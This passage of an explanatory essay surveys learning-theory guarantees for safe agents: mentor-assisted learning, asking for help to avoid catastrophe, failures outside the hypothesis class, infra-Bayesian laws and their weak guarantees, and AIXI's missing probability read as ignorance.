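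Kosoy's agent can do much better than its adviser, whereas Mentee and the pessimist are only guaranteed to do no worse than their mentor in the limit. Kosoy's guarantee requires a finite class and a stricter assumption about the helper. A mentor who never takes the best action would still be a valid benchmark for Mentee but would not qualify as a sane adviser.

### Asking for help without a prior

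Kosoy's agent needs a list of hypotheses and a posterior over them. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace both with an assumption that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If the agent takes the action the mentor would take in another situation, instead of the one the mentor would take in the current situation, the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step changes by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. With L = 0.5 and a distance of 0.01, copying adds at most 0.005 to the risk. The agent asks for help when a situation is too unlike those it has asked about before.

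The goal is to keep the agent's total probability of catastrophe close to the mentor's, which is much stricter than sublinear regret. An agent that runs a one-in-a-million risk at each of a million steps has a tiny average risk, but only a 37 percent chance of surviving all of them.

Similarity alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any agent that asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would certainly avoid it. The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn by ordinary prediction. A class is simple enough if it has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force the best predictor to make when some policy in the class is always right. For a class of N policies, this dimension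 is at most log₂ N. The agent's total extra risk and the rate at which it asks for help then both go to zero as the number of steps grows.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends this to reward. It considers Markov decision processes with infinitely many states and irreversible actions, and compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state but then follows its own trajectory. The agent can therefore lose reward by choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the same state, or by ending up in worse states. The paper proves that any algorithm with a general guarantee against catastrophe also keeps both losses small. Regret and the number of requests for help both grow sublinearly, and regret includes the reward lost by falling into a trap that the mentor would have avoided.

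The regret bound grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants, the bound on average regret per step after a million steps is about 0.03 for one dimension and 0.53 for ten. The paper also points out that Kosoy's agent, with finitely many states, could eventually ask about every state. In the paper's own setting, the agent may never see the same state twice.

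These results need no prior over environments, but they do restrict the mentor. The class of all computable policies has infinite Littlestone dimension, because it contains a policy for every finite list of answers. A universal agent that treats every computable mentor as possible therefore cannot meet the condition that this dimension be finite.

### Failing outside the class

Most guarantees so far assume that the true environment is in the agent's class. But the real world is too large for an agent to model completely, and it may contain the agent itself or others as complex. Reflective oracles solve this second problem only in theory. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows by example that an agent can learn a broad class of environments and still not behave sensibly just outside it.

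Suppose an agent knows that working gives a reward of 1 and idling gives 0, whatever it observes. Its environment class contains only bandits, in which the probability of the next observation depends only on the current action. The agent idles as long as its observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. After the first break in the pattern, it works forever.

In any bandit the alternating pattern soon breaks, and the agent idles for at most about 2.2 steps on average. Its scaled regret is at most about 0.022 for γ = 0.99 and goes to zero as γ goes to 1, so by definition the policy learns the class. But in an environment where the observations keep alternating, it idles forever and gets no reward.

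If the alternating sequence is added to the class, the same problem arises with other sequences. Suppose the class contains all finite communicating POMDPs, and the agent idles as long as one symbol appears at exactly the square-free positions and the other everywhere else. (A number is square-free if no square above 1 divides it, so 6 and 10 are square-free but 12 is not.) A long run of this sequence is extremely unlikely under every POMDP in the class, so the policy still learns the class. Yet the sequence follows a simple rule and could easily occur in a real environment.

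Bayes-optimal agents are somewhat safer. If the class contains only environments that ignore the agent's actions, and at least one of them gives every finite sequence a positive probability, a Bayes-optimal agent never takes an action that is worse than another whatever it observes. This result no longer applies if the class also includes environments that respond to actions. The agent that believes false promises in Morse code is one example of what can then go wrong.

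Prediction is more robust here too. The essay reports a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about sequences in which every even bit is 1 and the odd bits are arbitrary, possibly incomputable. A version of Solomonoff's predictor learns to predict the even bits, although the whole sequence may lie outside the predictor's class. It is an open question whether it also learns the correct probability when the even bits are slightly random.

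### A guarantee for partial knowledge

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy helped to develop, replaces environments with laws. A law restricts how the environment may behave and leaves everything else open, so it corresponds to a set Λ of environments. The agent assigns no probabilities within the set and judges a policy by its worst case:

V(π, Λ) = the lowest value of V(π, ν) over all ν in Λ.

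The regret for a law is the highest worst-case value that any policy can reach, minus that of the agent. A family of policies learns a class of laws if its regret for every law goes to zero as γ goes to 1. If the true environment μ obeys Λ, it follows that

V(π, μ) ≥ V(π, Λ) ≥ (best worst-case value under Λ) − (regret for Λ).

If μ obeys one of the laws, the agent's value is therefore no more than slightly below the best worst-case value, even when no hypothesis describes μ completely.

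For example, suppose that under one law in the class, arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability at least 0.6 and arm B with probability at least 0.3. The probabilities may change at every step in a way that no program could compute. A patient agent that has learned this law still averages a reward of at least about 0.6. If the environment also obeys a second law in the class, under which B gives a reward of 1 with probability at least 0.85, the guarantee rises to about 0.85.

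*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the known results. The simple policy that learns ordinary bandits also learns every class of such bandit laws. Classes of finite communicating POMDP laws are learnable too, if the agent can get from any state to any other whatever the environment does within the law. In a countable learnable class, the policy that is optimal on average under any positive prior learns every law. The earlier theorem about Bayes-optimal agents therefore also applies to these laws. It has the same limitation, because laws that allow traps can make a class unlearnable.

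### Why the guarantee is weak

The essay nevertheless concludes that the guarantees proved so far are "pretty weak" because they apply only to the total reward. An agent can therefore waste whatever it gets beyond the worst case.

Suppose observation 1 brings a reward of 0.8, observation 0 brings nothing, and working adds 0.2. A law that allows any observations guarantees only 0.2 per step, which the agent gets if it always works and always observes 0. A policy that idles as long as the observations alternate earns an average of 0.4 per step in the alternating environment. This is more than the guaranteed 0.2, although working would have earned 0.6. Suppose also that the only laws considered are bandit laws that allow the same probabilities for observation 1 whichever action the agent takes. Under any such law that doesn't allow every probability from 0 to 1, a long alternation is very unlikely.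 The policy therefore has low regret for every law of this kind, yet it idles forever in the alternating environment.

More detailed laws can rule out such behaviour without describing the environment fully. Suppose observation 0 appears at the square-free positions and observation 1 everywhere else. This sequence obeys the simple law that every position divisible by 4 or 9 shows a 1, with no constraint on the other positions. An agent that always works gets at least 0.8 · 1/3 + 0.2 ≈ 0.47 per step under this law, while an agent that idled on the square-free sequence would get only about 0.31. The idle agent's regret for the law would therefore be high, so a policy that learns the law cannot idle there. This improves on classes of environments, where only a complete description of the sequence would have helped.

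The guarantee is useful only if the laws account for most of the good things that happen. In the essay's example, an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand but has no law about anything else. If the weather turns out fine and the agent finds a coin, it is already doing better than its worst case, so it can touch the stove without violating the guarantee.

One proposed remedy adds laws of the form "everything apart from the stove costs me at most so much on average". The essay argues that this fails because the law has to specify a period for the average. If the period is fixed, runs of bad luck would eventually become long enough to violate every such law. If the period is the agent's whole lifetime, the law would have to refer to the discount factor, and such laws can make a class unlearnable. For example, one law might be that the stove turns things to gold after it has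 burned the agent for half of its expected life, which the agent could test only by wasting half its life.

A defender of the theory replied in the comments that touching the stove is exploration, which any agent needs in order to learn, and that a natural algorithm would touch it only if some plausible hypothesis implied a benefit. The author answered that the agent in the example has already burned itself many times, and that the weather is what removes the guarantee. The defender then proposed a stricter criterion, under which the agent's policy must converge to one that remains optimal when a little noise is added to the law. The defender soon withdrew this first version because two laws can both be true and share no optimal policy.

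The reply shows that reasonable algorithms may behave better than the theorems require, but it does not prove that they must. According to the essay, even the policy that is optimal on average over the laws can act on the false promises in Morse code if its prior favours them.

### Reading AIXI's missing probability as ignorance

AIXI's mixture leaves some probability unassigned because it includes semimeasures, whose probabilities can sum to less than one. Researchers usually interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies and gets no further reward. Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* instead treats it as ignorance about what happens next. A semimeasure then stands for the set of all probability distributions that give every event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does.

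One approach evaluates a policy with the Choquet integral, which extends expected value to non-additive probabilities such as semimeasures. The integral equals the lowest expected value over the set of probability distributions compatible with the semimeasure, so an agent that maximises it is a max-min agent.

The two interpretations can lead to different choices. In an example from the paper, scaled to rewards between 0 and 1, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives a reward of 1, but half of the probability goes missing each time the agent takes it. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the missing half means death, always choosing the risky action has a value of 1/3, compared with 1/2 for the safe one, so the agent prefers the safe action. If it means ignorance, the agent assumes it will get the lowest possible reward from then on. When that reward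 is 0.5, the risky action has a value of 2/3, and the agent prefers it.

When 0 is among the possible rewards and none is negative, the worst case is the same as death, and the Choquet integral gives AIXI's usual value. The max-min agent is therefore AIXI when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and both ends are possible. It takes the worst case only over the probability that its mixture leaves unassigned, so a dogmatic prior can still keep it on arm A forever. Wyeth and Hutter write that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism, and that one could instead look for a principled way to distribute the missing probability.
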